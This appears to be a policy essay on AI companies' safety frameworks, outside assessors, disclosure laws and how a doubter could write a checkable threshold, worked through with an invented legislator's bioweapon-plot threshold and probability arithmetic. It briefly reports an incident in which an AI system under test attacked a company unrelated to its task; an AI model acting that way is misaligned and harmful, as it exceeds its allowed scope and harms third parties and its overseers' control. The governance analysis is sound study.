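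Applying both the old rule and the new one to the newest model is a simple way to tell the two readings apart. If the result is the same, the revision made no immediate difference and probably deserves the benefit of the doubt. If the old rule would have required a delay or a new safeguard and the new rule does not, the company should have to point to evidence that the danger is smaller than it had believed. Companies could easily publish this comparison with every revision.

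The direction of past changes is also evidence of whether a company revises its rules honestly. Suppose that when a model nears a threshold, an honest company is as likely to tighten the rule as to loosen it, while a self-serving company loosens it nine times in ten. A single loosening is then 1.8 times as likely from the self-serving company, which is weak evidence. Four loosenings in a row would be about ten times as likely, if each decision is independent of the others. But three loosenings and one tightening would be only about 1.2 times as likely, because a self-serving company would rarely tighten a rule.

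| Revision | Was a model near the line? | Effect on the company | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Yes, one level below it | Easier | The risk does not fit its new criteria |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Yes, Claude Opus 4 | Easier | None beyond calling the change minor |
| Anthropic drops the implied pause, February 2026 | Not yet, for the hardest safeguards | Easier later on | Unclear tests, rivals, slow governments |
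| Anthropic raises its research threshold, February 2026 | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 | Easier, though regular risk reports replace part of the duty | Unclear tests |
| OpenAI tightens monitoring and security, August 2026 | Yes, Astra | Harder, with delays and extra computing costs | A real incident and new test results |

The table slightly supports the suspicious reading. I would not just count the entries, because someone else could list the revisions differently, and a tightening that delays a company's main product deserves more weight than a change to a footnote.

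### What now presses on the companies from outside

In November 2026, OpenAI brought outside assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

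This is closer to a clinical trial's monitoring board than anything in the 2023 framework was. People who work on site can see which tests a company ran and discarded, and they don't lose a bonus if a launch is delayed. However, the 2025 framework left release decisions to OpenAI's leadership, so people on site could see a problem without being able to stop the release.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted its risk report. Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would otherwise be assessing its own work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review, which partly answers this objection.

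The White House accord of October 2026, as Panjabi describes it, asks companies for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. Because the accord is voluntary, it does little to deter companies from breaking their promises. It could make those promises easier to keep if every signatory slowed down at the same point, but that would require a shared threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet those duties.

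California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which would not change the decision of a company that would lose $10 billion by pausing. The state also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule may matter more than the fine, because developers can no longer change their thresholds quietly.

The legislators mostly left companies to choose their own thresholds, though, and a company that expects a court to read its promises has a reason to promise less. Both leading companies have written separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on reporting incidents to outsiders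 and on approving changes to the framework itself. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. If so, it could perhaps legally abandon some of them.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of rivals. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes one company cannot act alone, it should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. OpenAI has since moved in that direction with *People must remain in control of the future*, which on 30 November proposed a starting point for safety standards that all the companies would share. Under a common standard, each company would lose much less by pausing, if somebody could check whether the others had paused.

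### Whether commentators keep their word

A commentator who promises to change their mind has a milder form of the same problem. They set the threshold and judge whether an event has met it, and they may lose readers or allies if they admit that it has. Keeping the promise doesn't let a rival overtake them, but no law requires them to publish a justification for breaking it.

Karnofsky's case is the easiest to follow because he has both written about thresholds and worked on them. In 2024 he defined an if-then commitment as including a delay to development or deployment "if needed". He then led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and acknowledges that its biggest change was dropping an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He had written earlier that such commitments could contain escape clauses and that the main aim was regulation, so this is less of a reversal than it seems.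 But someone who had read only his definition would have expected a delay. He has explained publicly why he no longer favours promising one.

Noah Smith raised his estimate of the risk without waiting for the smaller harms he had expected to come first. He broke no commitment, because he had never promised to wait or said how much any particular event would change his estimate. For the same reason, his change of mind is not evidence that people keep to their thresholds.

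Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a badly misaligned AI system would fail in some minor job first, and events can test this. The Hugging Face incident arguably fits their prediction, because the model misbehaved during a test and OpenAI then tightened its controls. It also fits the view of people who fear loss of control, because an AI system attacked a company unrelated to its task. If neither side said beforehand how such a failure would change its estimate, both can claim the incident as support.

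Williams and Freund were more specific, writing in March 2026 that their verdict on version 3.0 would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and on whether other companies used it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's conduct that August and September suggests that it did not, although its own incident probably influenced it more than anything Anthropic had done. Williams and Freund could now revisit their verdict, and readers could check it against those two conditions.

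Forecasters have left a better record than commentators, but it doesn't show whether each forecaster changed their estimate by as much as they had said they would.

People who chose a foiled biological attack as their threshold have not yet had to act on it. In the meantime, they could publish the small reductions in their estimates of AI risk that years without such an attack justify, with dates and figures. A doubter who had done this would be easier to believe when promising to raise their estimate sharply after a foiled attack.

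## How to write a threshold that can be checked and acted on

Anyone who promises to take AI risk more seriously after a foiled biological attack has to say what would count as one, who will decide, and what they will do in response. The example threshold in this section belongs to Nora, an invented legislator who doubts that AI threatens human survival. Her numbers are also invented, and a real doubter could reasonably choose others.

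### The event

Nora's first draft is "I will worry more if terrorists nearly make a bioweapon with AI." People could argue for years about "nearly" and "with".

People can disagree about whether an event meets a threshold even when the wording is simple. In February 2026, prediction market bettors disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had given a "performance" at the Super Bowl. She had danced during the halftime show, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that the betting site Kalshi found the case too ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading. Polymarket, another betting site, decided that she had performed, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). The sites disagreed about an event that a huge audience had watched live, whereas most of the evidence about a biological plot would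 be secret.

AI policy has the same weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift" refers to a real biological danger but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. Even a precise number needs a stated method of measurement, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research didn't have one.

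Nora's second draft is longer:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, it becomes known that people tried to cause mass deaths with a disease that spreads from person to person, that they failed or the authorities stopped them, and that AI made a material difference to how far they got.

She then sets a standard of evidence for each of the four tests of a close call:

- For intent, messages, a confession or a court's findings must show that the plotters meant to kill at least 1,000 people.
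- For capability, a government laboratory must confirm that they had something that could have started an outbreak.
- For AI's contribution, the judges must think it at least 67 per cent likely that the plotters would have got less far without AI.
- For the remaining barriers, the judges must think that the attempt had at least a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people if nobody had intervened.

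She excludes written plans without any preparation, research without harmful intent, and plots in which undercover police supplied the essential help. She also excludes weapons that do not spread from person to person, because they provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

The dates refer to when the plot comes to light, so a plot from 2025 that the police reveal in 2028 would count. A question that doesn't specify which date counts can turn out to be ambiguous. The forecasting site Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already introduced one, and Metaculus had to resolve the question as ambiguous.

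Before using the statement, Nora should look for cases that would trigger it wrongly or fail to trigger it when they should. McCaslin and colleagues did this when they turned experts' vague suggestions into forecasting questions. Anthropic's five disclosed cases would not trigger Nora's threshold, because nobody has established harmful intent. Neither would a plot that police stopped very early, because there would be nothing for a laboratory to test. This is a weakness, since better police work would make the threshold less likely to be met. Nora accepts it because an early arrest leaves little evidence of how far the plotters would have got.

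McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted questions whose answers were nearly certain. If Nora required a 90 per cent chance of a million deaths, she could be almost sure that the event would never happen, so she would expect to learn little from the answer.

### The judges and what they may see

Nora now names three people to judge the case: a retired judge who has tried terrorism cases, a microbiologist who has worked on biodefence, and a researcher who has run trials measuring how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Two of the three must agree. None of them may work for an AI company, invest in one, or belong to the police force that made the arrests.

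Metaculus uses a similar arrangement, called a Resolution Council, for questions it thinks could be among its most important 1 per cent. A person or group named in advance decides how the question resolves. Metaculus can choose a replacement if a member is unavailable.

Polymarket shows why the judges' interests matter. It sends disputed bets to a vote among people who hold a digital token called UMA. The Defiant (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that, in roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputed markets, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes.

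Nora's judges would need to see the seized messages, the laboratory results and the plotters' conversations with the AI system. They would publish a verdict on each of the four tests, with their reasons and level of confidence, but leave out technical details that could help another attacker.

A government might refuse to show them the evidence. Metaculus warns that a question is biased towards "no" if the burden of proof is heavy or the evidence is hard to find. If Nora treated a refusal as a "no", she would lower her estimate of AI risk even though the plot may well have been real.

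Nora therefore copies two other outcomes from Metaculus. A question resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but its wording doesn't cover them. In an ambiguous case, Nora will ask the judges for a probability. If they annul the question, she will leave her estimate unchanged and rewrite the statement.

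An event can also fit the wording of a threshold but not its purpose. Suppose the plotters took one useful step from a chatbot, but the same step was on the label of a product they had already bought. A careless definition would call the plot AI-assisted. Nora therefore adds a sentence saying that the threshold is meant to show whether AI has removed an obstacle that keeps people from starting a pandemic. The judges may reject a case that fits the wording but not this purpose, but they must be unanimous and explain why.

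Metaculus is stricter and follows the written criteria wherever it reasonably can, because forecasters based their predictions on them. A government should probably be strict too if companies will plan around its threshold. Nora's threshold mainly binds Nora, so she can give her judges more freedom.

### Three estimates that agree

Nora puts the existential risk from AI at 0.5 per cent and the chance of her event at 10 per cent over the five years. At first she writes that the event would raise her estimate to 3 per cent, and that she would stay at 0.5 if nothing happened. These figures contradict one another:

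0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.75 per cent

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives a similar example, in which someone starts at 10 per cent, thinks about a related event, and finds that their answers imply 13. The post treats the mismatch as useful because thinking about the event has shown the person something about their own beliefs. But Nora still has to decide which number to change. She could raise her present estimate, but she concludes instead that 3 per cent was too high for a plot in which a human supplied the intent, and that five quiet years should reassure her a little.

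| | Chance | Estimate of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.5% |
| If the event happens | 10% | 1.4% |
| If it does not happen | 90% | 0.4% |

The figures are now consistent, since 0.10 × 1.4 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.5. Nora can also use them in an ambiguous case. If the judges think there is a 50 per cent chance that a plot met all four tests, her estimate should be 0.9 per cent, halfway between 0.4 and 1.4.

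The same post rules out events that overlap with the outcome they are meant to predict. Nora couldn't use "a plot that proves AI is an existential risk", because she would have to settle the dispute to know whether one had happened.

### The action, the expiry date and revisions

If the judges confirm a close call, Nora will publish her new estimate within 30 days. She will also vote for a bill that stops companies from releasing their most capable models until independent testers have checked them for dangerous biological abilities. Her staff will draft the bill now.

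Disaster relief shows why the preparation should come first. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2011 famine in Somalia, which followed 11 months of early warnings. During several months of urgent warnings, donors gave only 47 per cent of what the relief appeal requested. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the full original request, but by then the situation was so much worse that the amount requested nearly doubled.

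Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose setting money aside beforehand and writing down the forecast, the action, its cost and the person responsible. Naming someone matters because people can value a warning and still do nothing. In a trial of rainfall alerts in England and Wales, 86 per cent of emergency responders called the alerts useful, but only 59 per cent reported acting on the advisory ones.

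Some AI companies already name who decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA with five levels of model risk. The risk assessment has to be approved by the head of a business unit at the fourth level and by an independent committee at the fifth, although NVIDIA's example of such a committee is its own ethics committee.

A threshold also needs an expiry date, because the world it describes will change. Under the Red Cross's system for acting on forecasts, a full plan lasts five years and a simplified one lasts two, according to Anticipation Hub. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) had approved 21 simplified plans by June 2025, five of which had been activated by floods, a cold wave or a heatwave, according to its *Pilot phase Review* (2025). Nora's event statement runs for five years, and if there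 is no close call in that time, she has to publish the lower estimate of 0.4 per cent. The bill runs for only two years, because tests designed for the AI models of 2026 may be useless by 2029.

Nora may revise the wording once a year, in January, but never while the judges are considering a case. With each revision she will publish the old wording and say whether it would have given a different result. Metaculus is also reluctant to clarify a question that has been open for a long time, because doing so can change the meaning of forecasts people have already made. It does correct resolutions that turn out to be wrong, and Nora's judges may also reopen a case if new evidence appears.

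### What false alarms do

The judges may need months to reach a verdict, but people will want to act on the first reports. Suppose that 2 per cent of years contain a real close call, which is roughly Nora's 10 per cent over five years. Suppose also that the threshold, applied to first reports, detects 70 per cent of real close calls and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years.

In 1,000 such years, 20 would have a real close call, and the threshold would catch 14 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 49 of the other 980. Only 14 of the 63 alarms, or about 22 per cent, would be real, even though the threshold rarely gives a false alarm, because real close calls are so rare.

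An alarm should therefore raise Nora's estimate much less than a confirmed event would. If the alarm has a 22 per cent chance of being real, her estimate should rise from 0.5 per cent to about 0.62 per cent, rather than to the 1.4 per cent that a confirmed event would justify.

Reducing misfires would do more to make alarms reliable than catching every close call. If the threshold caught all 20 close calls but still misfired in 5 per cent of other years, only 29 per cent of alarms would be real. If it still caught 14 but misfired in just 1 per cent of other years, 59 per cent of alarms would be real.

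The United States has had this problem with BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks. *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them linked to an attack or a threat to public health. Laboratories had analysed millions of samples, and fewer than one in 10,000 set off an alarm, but every alarm was false because there were no attacks to detect.

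The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that local health officials learned to disregard the alarms, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes rabbit fever had set off most of them. DHS denied that these were false positives, because the samplers had picked up the DNA that the tests looked for. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, replied that an alarm without an attack is a false positive for anyone who has to respond. The committee was right, because the cities wanted to know about attacks and the DNA was only an indicator of one.

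The auditors also found that DHS lacked reliable information about which attacks BioWatch could detect. Nora will have the same difficulty with her 70 per cent, because people eventually notice misfires but nobody can count the plots that a threshold missed. DHS has still kept BioWatch going, and its *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026) offered about $10 million in new funding.

### When an alarm justifies acting

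An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. The simplest rule is to act when

probability of the danger × loss the action would avert > cost of the action

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) explains it in terms of regret, which is how much worse off people are than they would have been with a perfect forecast. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause without protection, and C the cost of protection. Acting on a false alarm leads to a regret of C, while failing to act before a disaster leads to a regret of L − C, because people with a perfect forecast would still have paid for protection. Acting is better when p × (L − C) is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p × L > C.

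The lowest probability that justifies an action is therefore C ÷ L. Here are three possible responses to an alarm about a particular AI model, again with invented figures. If the alarm is real, the loss is the expected harm from other people trying the same thing.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the alarm is real | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records and warn other AI companies in confidence | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
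| Limit the model's advanced biology help to vetted users for a month | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Halt all use of the model for six months | $20 billion | $40 billion | 50% |

An alarm with a 22 per cent chance of being real justifies the first two responses, but not the halt.

Steps that take little money or effort should have a low threshold, because people can repeat them after many false alarms. A low threshold also suits steps that people can undo quickly. If the judges dismissed an alarm after a week, the company could lift its month of restrictions early and save most of the $50 million. The Los Angeles Times (2019) describes how soldiers respond to alarms from biological sensors by putting on masks and protective suits, which they take off if the alarm was false. Emptying a stadium is much harder to undo, and the panic could hurt people.

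A false alarm can cost more than the wasted action. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add a term for this, which covers the work of undoing the preparations and the damage to people's trust. If D is that extra cost, the rule becomes

p × L > C + (1 − p) × D

For a halt, D could be very large, because customers may have moved to a rival and officials may hesitate before the next alarm. Emergency responders in Britain seem to reason similarly. They said that if floods followed fewer than 70 per cent of alerts, they could do little more than raise awareness. In the areas one study examined, floods had followed only 9 of 36 advisory alerts (25 per cent), close to the figure for Nora's alarms.

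People who agree on the probability of an attack can still disagree about what to do. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI model for weather forecasting, points out that the ratio of the cost of acting to the loss it would prevent varies between users, so some should act on a small chance of a severe event and others only when it is nearly certain. A company that sells an AI model bears most of the cost of a halt, while the public bears most of the loss from an attack, so the company will want a higher threshold than the public.

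The rule counts only the loss that an action would avert. This matters when the loss is human extinction, because even a one-in-a-million chance of it outweighs almost any cost, and the rule would otherwise justify a halt after every rumour. A six-month halt by one company might hardly change the risk of extinction, and could increase it if a less careful rival took the lead. Nobody can estimate these effects well, so Nora bases her decisions on the harm from a repeated plot. Someone with a much higher estimate of existential risk would reasonably accept more expensive steps.

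### A ladder of indicators

A threshold based on a single event is easy to remember, but Nora would learn nothing definite until the event happened and would then have to do everything at once. She could instead use a ladder of indicators, each with its own response, and require stronger evidence for the more drastic responses. The British rainfall alerts worked like this, with three levels for a 10, 20 or 40 per cent chance of extreme rain.

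| Indicator | Nora's response |
|---|---|
| In a randomised trial, beginners with current AI models succeed at laboratory tasks three times as often as beginners without AI | Hold hearings and pay for a repeat of the trial |
| Investigators trace a suspicious order for genetic material to someone who had AI's help and meant harm | Vote to make AI companies report suspected plots within days |
| The judges confirm a close call | Publish the new estimate and vote for the testing bill |
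| The judges confirm a second close call within two years | Vote to halt the release of more capable models until the safeguards improve |

More indicators mean more false alarms if any one of them can justify a drastic response. Ten independent indicators that each misfire in 5 per cent of years would produce at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of years.

Requiring two indicators to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose a second indicator is as good as the first and their errors are independent.

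| Rule | Real close calls caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 70% | 22% |
| Either of two | 91% | 16% |
| Both of two | 49% | 80% |

Requiring either of two indicators suits cheap steps, and requiring both suits a halt, which needed a probability of at least 50 per cent. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* similarly found that an early, uncertain forecast can become valuable when people pair it with a later, better one. They can start preparing on the first and take the more expensive step on the second. The two indicators must be independent, though, so two newspapers that quote the same police statement count as one.

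The easiest indicators to check may not be the most useful. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier attempts to produce forecasting questions automatically relied on regular data such as weather and share prices, which limited their usefulness. The forecasting company Good Judgment calls this kind of problem the "rigor-relevance trade-off". Its answer, as Luckbox describes it, is to ask a cluster of precise questions that together bear on the larger one. *Improving judgments of existential risk* points out that this works only if the events they ask about are real precursors of the danger. For example, a trial with beginners would be a poor first indicator if the most likely attacker is a trained biologist.

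The ladder also needs an indicator that would lower Nora's concern. Years without a known close call do this only slowly, because some plots stay secret. A better indicator would be a pair of large laboratory trials, run by independent teams with the best AI models of 2028, at least one of them with trained biologists. If both trials rule out that AI raises the success rate by more than half, Nora will lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent and oppose extra restrictions on biology questions. She thinks this result is 30 per cent likely. To be consistent, she must also raise her estimate to about 0.54 per cent if the trials take place and do not give this result.

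Such trials would reassure Nora about misuse, but not about loss of control. To address loss of control, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question about whether there would be a great advance in making AI safe. The answer would be yes if, for example, Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of AI models, or a panel he chose, judged by 2027 that progress in understanding language models had been at or above the 80th percentile of expectations. Naming a judge makes the question answerable, but Olah co-founded Anthropic, so Nora would want someone without a stake in an AI company. She would also ask the judge to write down their expectations now, because people easily misremember what they expected once they know what happened.
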